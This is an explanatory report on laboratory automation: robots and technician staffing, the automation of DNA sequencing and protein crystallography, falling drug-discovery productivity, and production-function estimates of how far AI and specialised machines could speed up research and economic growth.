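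Two-armed robots have done better when people prepared their surroundings. The retinal-cell system used Maholo, a two-armed robot fixed at a workstation, which handles pipettes and dishes much like those people use. According to the review, the system tested 143 sets of culture conditions. Maholo's arms are more versatile than a plate mover, but it stays in one place and follows programmed movements. It is therefore strong evidence that cell culture can be automated, but weaker evidence that a robot could walk into any laboratory and start work.

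Published results from humanoids doing routine laboratory work are hard to find. According to an undated article from Argonne National Laboratory on AZoM, a materials-science website, no humanoids were working in Argonne's automated laboratories, which used arms on rails and plate-handling machines. The whole system could work overnight but was not yet faster than a human scientist, according to the same article. Ilke Arslan, who helps to lead Argonne's work on autonomous discovery, thought that humanoids might be "just 10 to 15 years away", but she does not explain how she reached that estimate, and because the article is undated, it is unclear when the 10 to 15 years began.

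### The case for each kind of machine

Purpose-built lines are available now, and they are precise because they are specialised. AutoDNA positions its equipment to within micrometres. A tapered holder or a fixed rail can guarantee a position that a humanoid would have to find with cameras and fingers. Purpose-built lines can also do things no hand could, such as fill 384 wells at once. Most plate experiments would be slower if a humanoid holding a pipette replaced the dispenser.

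These lines are hard to adapt when researchers change their minds. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* blames narrow design for the many automated systems that sit underused in laboratories. Ginkgo sells reconfigurable equipment and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the earlier break-even calculations support it. Dion Antonopoulos, who leads Argonne's biosciences division, told AZoM that scientific inquiry is "a meandering path" and that laboratories must be able to switch workflows.

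The strongest argument for general-purpose robots is that they could do many rare tasks that do not individually justify a special machine. A ten-minute job done once a week takes less than nine hours a year, so a machine that needed 100 hours of integration would take more than 11 years to save that much time. But a laboratory may have 100 such jobs, which together take about 870 hours a year, nearly half of a full-time job. One robot that could do them all might be worth having.

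That robot would still have to be taught the jobs. If teaching and checking each one took ten hours, the total would be 1,000 hours, more than the robot would save in a year. General-purpose robots become attractive for rare tasks when they can follow a short demonstration or a written protocol, which is where the models in *AutoBio* fell short. Before then, mobile robots and better fixtures will probably take over many of the transport jobs, leaving the humanoid with the awkward ones.

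### How many technicians an automated laboratory needs

If A-Lab's 0.8 repairs a day take half an hour each, and restocking, cleaning and handling waste take another two hours a day, the line needs 2.4 hours of human labour a day, or about 17 hours a week. One full-time technician could therefore look after two such lines. This rough estimate leaves out the experts who check the results, who could easily need more time than the technician.

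At 21 samples a day, the technician spends about seven minutes on each. If making a sample by hand would take 70 minutes of work, automation lets each worker produce ten times as many samples. Adding more lines does not raise that ratio, so testing a hundred times as many ideas would still take ten times as many people unless the work per sample fell further.

Most laboratories would run short of machines before they ran short of technicians. At $40 an hour, 17 hours of technician time a week costs about $35,000 a year. A $1 million line that lasts five years costs $200,000 a year before reagents. The jobs also vary in how much training they need. Emerald recruited many of its operators from Amazon, but repairing a broken instrument may require an engineer, who is harder to find.

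A general-purpose robot that did half of the technician's work would save about $17,500 a year on each line. If it cost $100,000 and lasted five years, it would have to serve at least two lines to pay for itself, and maintenance and supervision would raise that number. The robot would be easier to justify if it were much cheaper or if technicians were in short supply.

Timing is a more serious problem than total hours. Someone who works from nine to five on weekdays is present for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A fault at a random moment would wait an average of 15 hours for attention, mostly because of weekends. If each experiment depends on the last, a gripper that jams on Friday evening can delay the project by more than two days.

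A large facility can solve this by sharing staff across its lines. Ten lines that each need 17 hours of work a week would keep one person busy around the clock, which takes four or five full-time employees. A few more would help when jobs clash. A laboratory with one line would need the same four or five people for round-the-clock cover, but they would have only 17 hours of work a week to share between them.

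A small laboratory can load enough supplies to last the night and use software to route work around a broken station. It might also share an on-call technician with neighbouring laboratories. A general-purpose robot could be most useful here, because it could stand by all night even if it were rarely needed. But it would have to clear jams and replace broken parts it had not encountered before, which are among the hardest tasks for a robot.

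## What followed when DNA sequencing and protein structure work were automated

Biologists used specialised instruments to multiply the output of DNA sequencing and protein crystallography, and people kept doing the tasks that were hard to automate. No robot that could work like a technician was involved. Drug companies automated the testing of compounds just as thoroughly, yet the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling. Automation can therefore increase the number of experiments without increasing the results they are meant to produce.

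### From gels to glass surfaces

Sequencing means reading the order of the four chemical letters, or bases, in DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. No machine in routine use can read it from end to end, so researchers break the DNA into fragments, read those, and use software to fit the readings together.

Until late 2007, the large American sequencing centres used a method invented by Frederick Sanger. An enzyme copies a DNA fragment, and a few altered bases stop the copying at random points, which produces copies of every length. Each altered base carries a dye that shows which letter it is. An electric field pulls the copies through a gel. The shortest travel fastest, so a detector records the colours in the order of the letters. In the early machines, technicians poured a slab of gel between glass plates and loaded the samples by hand. Capillary machines replaced the slab with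 thin tubes, and filled and loaded them automatically.

Automation removed much of the manual work, but each capillary still read one fragment at a time. The National Human Genome Research Institute, the US agency that funded the centres, assumes that each reading covered 500 to 600 bases and that a good genome needed six readings of every position. A genome therefore needed about 33 million readings, or some 340,000 runs on a machine with 96 capillaries, a typical number. A faster loading robot would not have reduced the number of readings or runs. Researchers also usually had to grow each fragment in bacteria and purify it separately.

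Massively parallel sequencing puts the DNA fragments on a single glass surface. In the most common version, an enzyme first copies each fragment into a small cluster of identical strands. The machine floods the surface with dyed bases. One base joins each strand, and a chemical block prevents a second from joining. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each spot gives that cluster's next letter. The machine then removes the dye and the block and repeats the cycle. After 150 cycles, it has read 150 letters from each cluster.

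How many times the machine pumps liquid depends on the number of cycles, and is the same for a thousand clusters as for a billion. In the earlier formula for the time a step takes, *a* + *bn*, the new machines cut *b*, the extra time per item, almost to zero. All the fragments are also prepared together in one tube, so nobody has to grow millions of separate samples. The glass surface made most of the handling of each sample unnecessary, whereas copying a technician's movements would have only made that handling faster.

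### What a genome costs

For more than 20 years, NHGRI staff tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome. These figures come from the full series in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

| Date | Cost per genome | Type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | Capillary |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | Capillary |
| January 2008 | $3,063,820 | Massively parallel |
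| October 2008 | $342,502 | Massively parallel |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | Massively parallel |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | Massively parallel |
| May 2022 | $525 | Massively parallel |

Six years of improving the capillary process cut the cost of DNA sequencing 13-fold. Over the next four years, machines that used a new method cut it more than 900-fold. The cost then took over a decade to fall another 15-fold, so the largest gains came from one change of method.

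Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute the fall in cost partly to the new machines, but also to economies of scale and better sample preparation. From 2008, the series assumes that researchers can compare their readings with an existing human genome, which is easier than assembling one from nothing. But the newer machines produce shorter readings and have to cover each position 30 times instead of six, so the cost fell about 900,000-fold per letter read but only 180,000-fold per genome.

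The official series ends in May 2022. Illumina (2025) puts the current price at around $200. In February 2026, its rival Element Biosciences announced a benchtop machine that it says can sequence a genome for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe to Toe with Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026). Both prices are manufacturers' claims, and NHGRI warns that companies differ in what they include, so these prices can't simply be added to the end of the table.

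Cheaper sequencing was also worse for some purposes. Large rearrangements of DNA are hard to detect from short fragments, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write that detecting them became less feasible after the switch. Machines that read much longer fragments can find these rearrangements, but at a higher price. Oxford Nanopore, which makes such machines, is aiming for about $345 per genome, according to Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update*.

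### After reading DNA became cheap

Some of the work moved to the steps before and after sequencing. According to Illumina, early users found sample preparation slow and arduous and needed their own specialists to analyse the data. NHGRI's cost series leaves out most of that analysis, including finding the differences between genomes and interpreting them.

The genetic cause of a disease is easier to find when one variant has a very strong effect. Comparing the protein-coding DNA of a few patients and their relatives may then be enough, as researchers first showed in 2010. Common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease often involve dozens or hundreds of variants. Most of these variants have weak effects and lie outside the protein-coding regions, where it is difficult to tell which gene they act on. Researchers have linked more than 70,000 variants to human traits, but a statistical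 link does not explain how a variant causes disease.

Doctors have found sequencing most useful where the result can change treatment. For example, reading a tumour's DNA can help them choose a drug, a practice Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe as increasingly routine in cancer care. For common diseases, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect the next bottleneck to be combining data from millions of patients in ways those patients have agreed to.

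Cheaper sequencing machines may now make little difference to the total cost. If a specialist who costs $100 an hour spends two hours interpreting a genome that cost $200 to sequence, the total is $400, and free sequencing would only halve it.

### Robots for protein crystals

A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms. To find it by X-ray crystallography, researchers make the protein, purify it, grow a crystal and record how the crystal scatters X-rays. They often can't predict which solution will make a protein crystallise, so they try hundreds.

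Crystallisation robots test protein in very small drops, which helps because purified protein is often scarce. A plate might test 96 solutions with 100 nanolitres of protein in each, or about 10 µL in all. Drops of 1 µL, a practical size for pipetting by hand, would use ten times as much. An automated camera photographs the drops over the following days and weeks, so nobody has to check them all under a microscope.

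Someone usually still has to lift the crystal out of its drop with a tiny loop and freeze it. But the loop sits on a standard metal pin, which a robotic sample changer can pick out of a tank of liquid nitrogen and place in the beam. Researchers can therefore post frozen crystals to a synchrotron and run the measurements from home. Many beamlines take a few minutes per crystal. At five minutes each, including the time to swap crystals, one beamline would measure 288 crystals in 24 hours.

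### What structural genomics achieved

In 2000, the US government launched the Protein Structure Initiative to apply this machinery on a large scale. Its main goal, according to *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline*, was to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. Laboratories would measure the structures of representative proteins, and software would use them to model related proteins. *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* describes two phases. The first developed the methods and ran until 2005, and in the second, four large centres used those methods at scale.

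The automated centres were productive, but their success rate was low. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* gives the results at each stage for one American centre, SSGCID.

| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gene cloned | 4,178 | |
| Soluble protein made | 2,376 | 57% |
| Protein purified | 1,483 | 62% |
| Usable crystals grown | 726 | 49% |
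| X-ray structure solved | 226 | 31% |

About 5% of the cloned genes led to an X-ray structure, or 6% including structures found by another method. Some proteins were probably still in progress, so the final rate may have been a little higher. Running every robot ten times faster would have produced more structures, but the centre would still have lost about 17 proteins for each one it solved. Even if every purified protein had crystallised and given a structure, the rate would have been only 35%.

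Other groups had similar trouble. Büssow, Scheich and colleagues had high-throughput procedures for every step from cloning to calculating the structure, but in *Structural genomics of human proteins* (2005) they still called the supply of suitable protein a major bottleneck. *Naegleria fowleri*, a later SSGCID paper about a deadly amoeba, reports success with 11% of its targets and describes this rate as higher than usual.

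Proteins embedded in cell membranes are especially difficult to work with because they tend to clump together when removed from the membrane. *High-throughput production of human proteins for crystallization* describes a list of 1,269 human proteins. For proteins that cross a membrane, the researchers included only the parts that lie inside the cell. This was a sensible way to get more structures, but it left out the parts embedded in the membrane, which are the hardest to work with.

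These programmes' share of the world's output is harder to estimate. *Getting a Grip on Complexes* credits them with about half of the structures newly added to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, until early 2008. That figure probably refers only to proteins unlike any already in the archive, because the archive held about 50,000 structures by then, and one of the four large American centres had produced only about a thousand after the second phase ended.

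### Cryo-electron microscopy and AlphaFold

Cryo-electron microscopy does not require protein crystals. Researchers spread a protein solution on a small metal grid and freeze it so quickly that the water becomes a glassy solid instead of forming ice crystals. An electron microscope photographs the scattered molecules, and software sorts hundreds of thousands of faint images by viewing angle and combines them into a three-dimensional map.

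A cryo-electron microscope can do most of its work unattended. A loader holds a dozen grids of frozen samples, and software finds areas where the ice is thin enough, focuses the beam and records thousands of images a day. Better cameras made the method precise enough to produce detailed structures in the early 2010s. It has been especially useful for membrane proteins and large complexes that would not crystallise. But many proteins stick to the surface of the water film before it freezes, where they may fall apart or all face the same way, so preparing a good grid can take much longer than imaging it.

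Even with this machinery, measured structures fell far behind DNA sequences. According to *PredPPCrys*, the Protein Data Bank held 82,146 structures from X-ray crystallography in August 2013. These made up 88.3% of its contents, so the total was about 93,000. One large database alone listed more than 32 million protein sequences at the time, or nearly 350 for every structure.

AlphaFold closed much of this gap by predicting structures. The 2020 version learned from structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018, when the archive held about 140,000. It also compares each protein with related sequences from very large databases, which would not exist without cheap sequencing. Much of the archive came from ordinary laboratories, and journals' requirement that scientists deposit their structures in a common format was probably as important as automation in producing the training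 data.

The archive reached 200,000 measured structures in early 2023, and by then AlphaFold had supplied predictions for about a thousand times as many proteins. Researchers still need experiments to answer many questions that a predicted shape does not settle, such as how a protein moves or exactly where a new drug binds. These experiments can be harder than the ones AlphaFold replaced.

### Faster screening and fewer drugs per dollar

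The largest industrial lines for high-throughput drug screening can test over 100,000 compounds a day, roughly ten times as many as Eve. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the cost of such tests fell tenfold after the mid-1990s and that in the 1980s and 1990s chemists became about 800 times as productive at making compounds to test.

Over the same period, drug research became steadily less efficient. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. This pattern is known as Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law of computing with "Moore" spelled backwards.

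High-throughput screening can't have started this decline, which began about four decades earlier. Screening is also only a small part of the cost of a drug, so making it free would save little. Most of the cost comes from candidates that fail. These points don't explain why such large gains in the early steps did not produce better candidates for the expensive later steps.

#### The case for blaming the tests

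Scannell and Bosley argue that many screening tests are poor guides to what works in patients. They call a test's correlation with the later outcome its predictive validity, ρ. If both test scores and clinical results follow a bell curve, the probability that a compound with a given score is good enough is

P = 1 − Φ((*r* − ρ*y*) / √(1 − ρ²))

Here *y* is the compound's test score and *r* is the clinical standard it must reach, both in standard deviations above the average. Φ is the cumulative normal probability used earlier in expected improvement. Suppose only the best 1% of compounds are good enough, so *r* is 2.33. The table compares a score that one compound in 10,000 reaches (*y* = 3.72) with one that one in 100,000 reaches (*y* = 4.26). A laboratory would normally have to test ten times as many compounds to find the higher score.

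| Predictive validity, ρ | One-in-10,000 score | One-in-100,000 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 61% |

At a correlation of 0.5, screening ten times as many compounds raises the chance of success from 29% to 41%, but a slightly better test raises it to 45%. With a very poor test, screening more compounds barely helps. A company that made its screening ten times faster by switching to a less realistic test could easily end up worse off.

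The history of antibiotics fits this argument. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that testing a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 was more productive than later screens of about 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. Hepatitis C is a more encouraging example. Drugs that attack the virus directly were impractical to develop until researchers got its genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells, which made screening useful by giving them something realistic to measure.

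They also suggest why the average test might have become worse. A test that predicts well leads to good drugs, and companies then have less reason to work on that disease. Poor tests stay in use for decades because the diseases they are used for remain uncured.

The weakness of this theory is that nobody can measure predictive validity properly. Companies test only a tiny fraction of compounds in people and never learn how the rejected ones would have performed. Scannell and colleagues themselves compare predictive validity to dark matter, which explains a lot but is very hard to observe. The antibiotic comparison is also a little unfair, because in 1930 there were hardly any effective antibacterial drugs, so a new one did not have to be especially good.

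#### Other explanations

That objection suggests another explanation, that the standard for new drugs has risen. Regulators ask for more evidence than they did in 1950, and a new drug has to compete with cheap older ones. In the example above, with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of success would drop from 29% to 8% if only the best 0.1% of compounds were good enough instead of the best 1%. Higher standards could account for a large part of the decline even if the tests had not changed.

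Another common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that people rarely define "easy" and tend to underestimate how hard the early discoveries were. They also consider the argument nearly circular, because the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find may be that they cost more to find.

*Plate-based diversity subset screening generation 2* cites survival rates for drug candidates as low as 10% in Phase II trials, when companies usually first test whether a drug works in patients. The average cost of bringing a drug to market at large companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*. Deloitte attributes the rise partly to more complex trials and patients who are harder to recruit, problems that faster screening does not solve.

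These explanations are compatible, and the available figures are not enough to determine how much each contributed. Predictive validity is the most useful explanation for a laboratory deciding what to automate, because it is the only one that depends on the choice of experiment.

The decline may have ended. Approvals have increased since about 2010, and Scannell and colleagues attribute some of this to using genetics to match drugs to patients. Drug Target Review cites Vertex and Regeneron, which choose diseases with strong human genetic evidence. Much of that evidence comes from cheap sequencing, so automation may have helped drug discovery more by improving the choice of target than by testing more compounds. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 79 new drugs reached patients worldwide in 2025, but that development took as long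 as at any time in the past decade.

### Conditions for success

DNA from a tulip and DNA from a tumour are chemically the same kind of molecule, so one machine can sequence both. Proteins vary much more, so in protein structure work, automation worked better for the steps after crystallisation than for those before it.

Automated DNA sequencing and protein structure work produced digital output. A sequence is a string of letters that anyone can store, compare and reuse, and a structure is a list of atomic positions.

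Demand was large and lasted for years, which made expensive machines worth developing. In 2003, NHGRI began funding sequencing capacity before deciding what the centres would sequence. Outside scientists proposed targets, and the programme eventually took on more than 250 projects.

The measurement was also useful to many fields. A genome can interest a cancer doctor, an evolutionary biologist and a plant breeder. Drug screening mostly met the first three conditions, since compounds come dissolved in standard plates, plate readers produce numbers and companies screen constantly. But a compound's activity against one protein is of little use outside the project that measured it, and may not even predict how patients respond.

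The table gives a rough judgement of how some other kinds of laboratory work compare.

| Work | Standard input | Digital output | Large, stable demand | Useful to many fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying dissolved molecules by mass spectrometry | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making new drug-like molecules | No | Yes | Yes, but each is different | Partly |
| Charging and discharging standard battery cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly batteries |
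| Making new inorganic solids | No | Often ambiguous | Limited | Partly |
| Measuring gene activity in cells | Yes, once extracted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growing realistic human tissue | No | Partly | Growing | Partly |

In chemistry and materials science, measurement fits the conditions better than synthesis. Once a sample is dissolved in a vial or sealed in a standard battery cell, an instrument can handle it like any other. Synthesis is harder to standardise because each product may need different ingredients, temperatures and purification. A-Lab had to deal with varied starting powders and ambiguous X-ray patterns from its products. Battery testing meets most of the conditions and is already highly automated, but adding machines doesn't shorten the time each battery takes to age.

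Cell biologists are unusually well placed to use DNA sequencers because they can convert what they want to measure into DNA. To measure gene activity, they extract RNA, the working copies of genes, and copy it into DNA that an ordinary sequencer can read, so they did not need a new industry to build machines for this. The method still depends on the cells being realistic. If cultured liver cells respond to a drug differently from a patient's liver, sequencing a million of them will precisely measure a response that the patient's liver would not have.

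Some kinds of synthesis come close to meeting the conditions. Machines make short pieces of DNA and short proteins by repeating the same few steps, adding one building block and washing away the excess each time. The movements are nearly the same whatever the product, so one design of machine can serve thousands of laboratories. Most other molecules have no such repeating cycle, and chemists who want to automate their synthesis have to find one or keep rearranging their equipment.

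## Whether specialised automation would speed up research and growth

Sequencing machines transformed one kind of measurement. A more ambitious argument holds that AI and specialised laboratory machines could speed up research in general, and the economy with it. It has five steps:

1. AI makes the thinking part of research cheap and abundant.
2. Experiments then hold back progress.
3. Specialised machines can multiply the number of experiments.
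4. More experimental results lead to better products and processes, which raise productivity.
5. Economic growth can therefore speed up before general-purpose robots exist.

### Whether AI makes thinking abundant

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research will be the main source of AI's economic value. They argue that most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning. AI would also have to act independently, work with images and other kinds of data, and keep a long project coherent. By the time it can do all of that, it could also do most other jobs, and automating those would be worth far more.

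This is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace researchers long before it replaces other workers. But for the first step, AI only has to propose worthwhile experiments faster than laboratories can run them, which doesn't require it to do everything a researcher does.

Other authors expect research automation to come first, beginning with AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If AI did the research, each improvement would add more than enough research effort to find the next one. AI systems might then become far more advanced within months, without any new computers.

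Two economic studies from 2026 reach less confident conclusions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and the second is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the condition requires at least 2. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability.

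Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that one extra point on a general index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it has been rising. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms, where answers are easy to check, but not at most other work.

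The first step of the argument requires much less than self-sustaining acceleration, so research thinking could still be plentiful without it. Narrow acceleration is a more serious problem for the argument, because an AI that is very good only at speeding up its own code would be of little use to a chemist.

### A production function for research

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*), Anthropic's Dario Amodei recommends studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a task. He wanted to know which other factors, such as the time cells take to grow, "become limiting factors when intelligence is very high".

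A simple production function shows how much these factors could matter. Let *C* be the amount of thinking, *E* the number of experiments and *R* the research output, all equal to 1 today. If thinking and experiments have equal weight,

R = [½C^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the scarcer input alone determines the output. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to

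R = 2 / (1/C + 1/E)

If thinking (C) increases a hundredfold and the number of experiments (E) stays the same, R is 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 2. If the number of experiments also increases sixfold, R is 2/(0.01 + 0.167), or about 11. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes R = √(CE), and the same changes give √100 = 10 and √600 ≈ 24.

| Elasticity, σ | Thinking × 100 | Experiments × 6 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
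| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.0 | 39 |

Extra experiments are more valuable when it is harder to replace them with thought. Once thinking is abundant, running six times as many experiments multiplies research output by nearly 6 if the elasticity of substitution between experiments and thought is 0.5, but by only 1.3 if it is 2.

These figures are illustrative. The equal weights are a guess, and the sixfold increase comes from the median acceleration factor, which measures the reduction in experiments needed rather than an increase in experiments run.

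The example also holds the number of experiments fixed, but a laboratory that spends less on thinking can spend more on experiments. Suppose it now spends half its budget on each. If thinking became almost free, it could double its experiments, and with an elasticity of 0.5 its output would rise about fourfold instead of twofold.

### What is known about the elasticity

Nobody seems to have measured how well thinking substitutes for experiments in a chemistry or biology laboratory. Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields whose results imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 in the median field, but that study looked at how the contributions of different people combine. It is good evidence that a weak contributor holds back a team, but much weaker evidence that a clever team is held back by a shortage of experiments.

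Jones also argues from history. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This suggests that other tasks soon limited progress, though the example does not precisely measure their effect.

AI research is better studied, and there computing power takes the place of the laboratory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how four AI companies changed their mix of research staff and computing as wages and computing prices changed. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, which would mean that good ideas can easily make up for a lack of computing power. When they counted only experiments close in size to the companies' largest models, the estimate was about zero.

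The second result is especially unreliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. They acknowledge that this effectively assumes the number of large experiments never changed. The two estimates are consistent with almost every possibility.

Other authors have to pick a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 for combining cognitive work with physical labour and equipment, which means enough thinking can eventually make up for any shortage of experiments. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for tasks within AI research, a value taken from an economic model of automation, and tests values from 0 to 0.83. For laboratory science, a value below 1 seems more plausible, because a chemist with a better idea can skip many bad experiments but still has to run the one that confirms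 it.

People who build or use self-driving laboratories disagree about what most limits the pace of research. According to OpenAI, the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, which automated laboratories are supposed to speed up. Huerta and colleagues expect the bottleneck in chemistry to move from producing data to combining different kinds of data, such as spectra and simulations. King thinks the individual parts of science can already be automated and that the central problem is integrating them.

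If Huerta and colleagues are right, extra experiments will soon produce more data than anyone can interpret, as happened on a small scale with A-Lab's X-ray patterns. Abundant AI thinking should help, but only if people can trust its interpretations.

### Which research the machines can reach

Jones expects the effects of AI to differ greatly between fields. A superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but the gain may be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. The table extends this idea to specialised machines. Its judgements are rough, and a single project may pass through several rows.

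| What the research needs | Examples | What specialised machines can do | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation only | Mathematics, software | Little beyond running computers | Computing power, in some fields |
| Plates or flow | Enzyme tests, quantum dots | Most of the repeated handling | Reactions, growth and new set-ups |
| Special facilities | Synchrotron studies, particle physics | Get more from each hour | Building more facilities |
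| Field work | Ecology, geology, crop trials | Record data and analyse samples | Seasons, travel and rough ground |
| Human trials | Drugs, vaccines, surgery | Process blood and tissue samples | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Full-scale production | Steel, chemicals, batteries | Control and test the process | Building and modifying plants |

Most of the progress in self-driving laboratories falls in the second row. General-purpose robots would probably help most with field work and full-scale production, where the surroundings vary and engineers can't rebuild them around a machine.

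#### An estimate from research spending

National statistics usually sort research spending by field, funder and type of cost, not by whether the work can be done in a microplate. Jones reports that labour accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending. The rest goes on equipment, buildings and materials.

Suppose half the labour cost pays for thinking and half for hands-on work, so each is a third of total spending. If specialised machines could take over between a quarter and a half of the hands-on work, they would do work that accounts for 8% to 17% of total spending. Both assumptions are guesses, and better data could change them a lot.

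Jones's model gives the most this could achieve. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed budget, making some tasks almost free speeds up research by

1 / (share of spending that remains)²

This expression is the same as Amdahl's law except for the square, which appears because the laboratory puts the money it saves into the remaining tasks.

| What becomes almost free | Share of spending that remains | Largest speed-up |
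|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 2/3 | 2.3 |
| Thinking and a quarter of hands-on work | 7/12 | 2.9 |
| Thinking and half of hands-on work | 1/2 | 4 |
| Thinking and all hands-on work | 1/3 | 9 |

On these assumptions, specialised machines raise the speed-up from 2.3 to between 2.9 and 4. Automating all the hands-on work would raise it to 9, so general-purpose robots could add a lot if they could do everything the specialised machines can't. Automating the last third of the hands-on work adds more to the speed-up than automating the first third, because by then the remaining hands-on work is the main bottleneck.

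Machines are not free. If they made half of the hands-on work ten times cheaper rather than free, the speed-up would be 3.3 instead of 4. The estimate also treats all research as one field, but a field that works entirely with plates might get most of the benefit, while one that depends on animals or excavations might get almost none.

Amodei's essay imagines millions of AI geniuses running at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's model, with an elasticity of 0.5, even these AIs could not make progress ten times faster if more than half of human research tasks had to happen away from a computer. But the model counts any machine that takes over a task as automation, so a liquid handler or an automated furnace can help remove that limit.

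### From results to productivity

In drug screening, more results haven't always led to more useful products. Even useful products may affect the economy less than their inventors hope. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response to Erdil and Barnett, summarises their historical evidence as showing that R&D has contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth. Other factors, such as investment in equipment, also make workers more productive.

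If research accounts for 20% of productivity growth, and research output quadruples while everything else stays the same, productivity growth would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6 times its old rate. A growth rate of 1.8% a year would rise to 2.9%. That would be a large increase by historical standards, but much less than fourfold. The 20% may be too low, because growth statistics can easily miss the benefits that one company's research brings to others.

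A second obstacle, Jones points out, is that the parts of an economy depend on one another much as research tasks do. If researchers made battery design ten times more productive but house building stayed the same, building would take up a larger share of costs, and its slow progress would increasingly limit overall growth. For growth to speed up a great deal, many kinds of research would have to improve.

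### Limits after the discovery

Time and money limit clinical trials more than a lack of robots does. A trial might need 1,000 patients and follow each for two years. If 50 hospitals each enrol two patients a month, recruitment takes ten months and the whole trial takes 34. Doubling the number of hospitals saves five months, or only about 15%. A robot could help take blood samples or move supplies, but it could not shorten the two-year follow-up.

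Laboratories can still make trials more productive by supplying better drug candidates. If better early tests raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many successful drugs. This is probably the best reply to the claim that trials would cancel out any gain from faster experiments.

AI could help companies prepare applications for regulatory approval and help regulators check them, but people would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. For example, a regulator could approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. That would save years in some cases, but the drug might shrink tumours without extending patients' lives.

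Building a factory takes time, money, permission and a lot of varied manual work. A company may also need a pilot plant to find out whether a material that performs well in a one-gram sample still works when made by the tonne. Specialised machines do much of the repetitive work inside a finished factory, but the workers who build it have to fit pipes, pull cables and correct mistakes on a site that changes every day. The case for general-purpose robots is therefore stronger in construction than in most laboratories, though projects would still have to wait for planning permission and for concrete to set.

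The automated laboratories also need instruments, and the companies that make pumps, detectors and robot arms need time to expand. If the number of instruments in use grew by 30% a year, it would take nearly seven years to grow sixfold. Investment in new production lines could shorten this. Some parts come from only a few suppliers, so one shortage could delay many laboratories.

Reagent costs may be less of a problem than OpenAI suggests. It argues that they become the limiting factor when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions, because suppliers often price commercial kits for work at human speed. But the 580 plates it reports for the GPT-5 protein campaign would hold only about 4.5 litres of reaction mixture if every well were full. That volume would cost less than $8,000 at the best earlier recipe's price of $1,676 a litre, not counting waste or the labour of preparing it. Supply is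 a more serious limit for materials that are scarce at any price, such as a patient's own cells.

### Faster growth and accelerating growth

Faster research can raise the growth rate for a while without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Economists often describe the growth rate of technology, *g*, with a formula like

g = δR^λ / A^β

In this formula, *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a positive β means new ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

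Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and a single round of laboratory automation quadruples research output, which then resumes its usual growth. Technology at first improves four times as fast, but its growth rate gradually returns to where it was as the easier discoveries run out. Technology ends up 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a large and lasting benefit.

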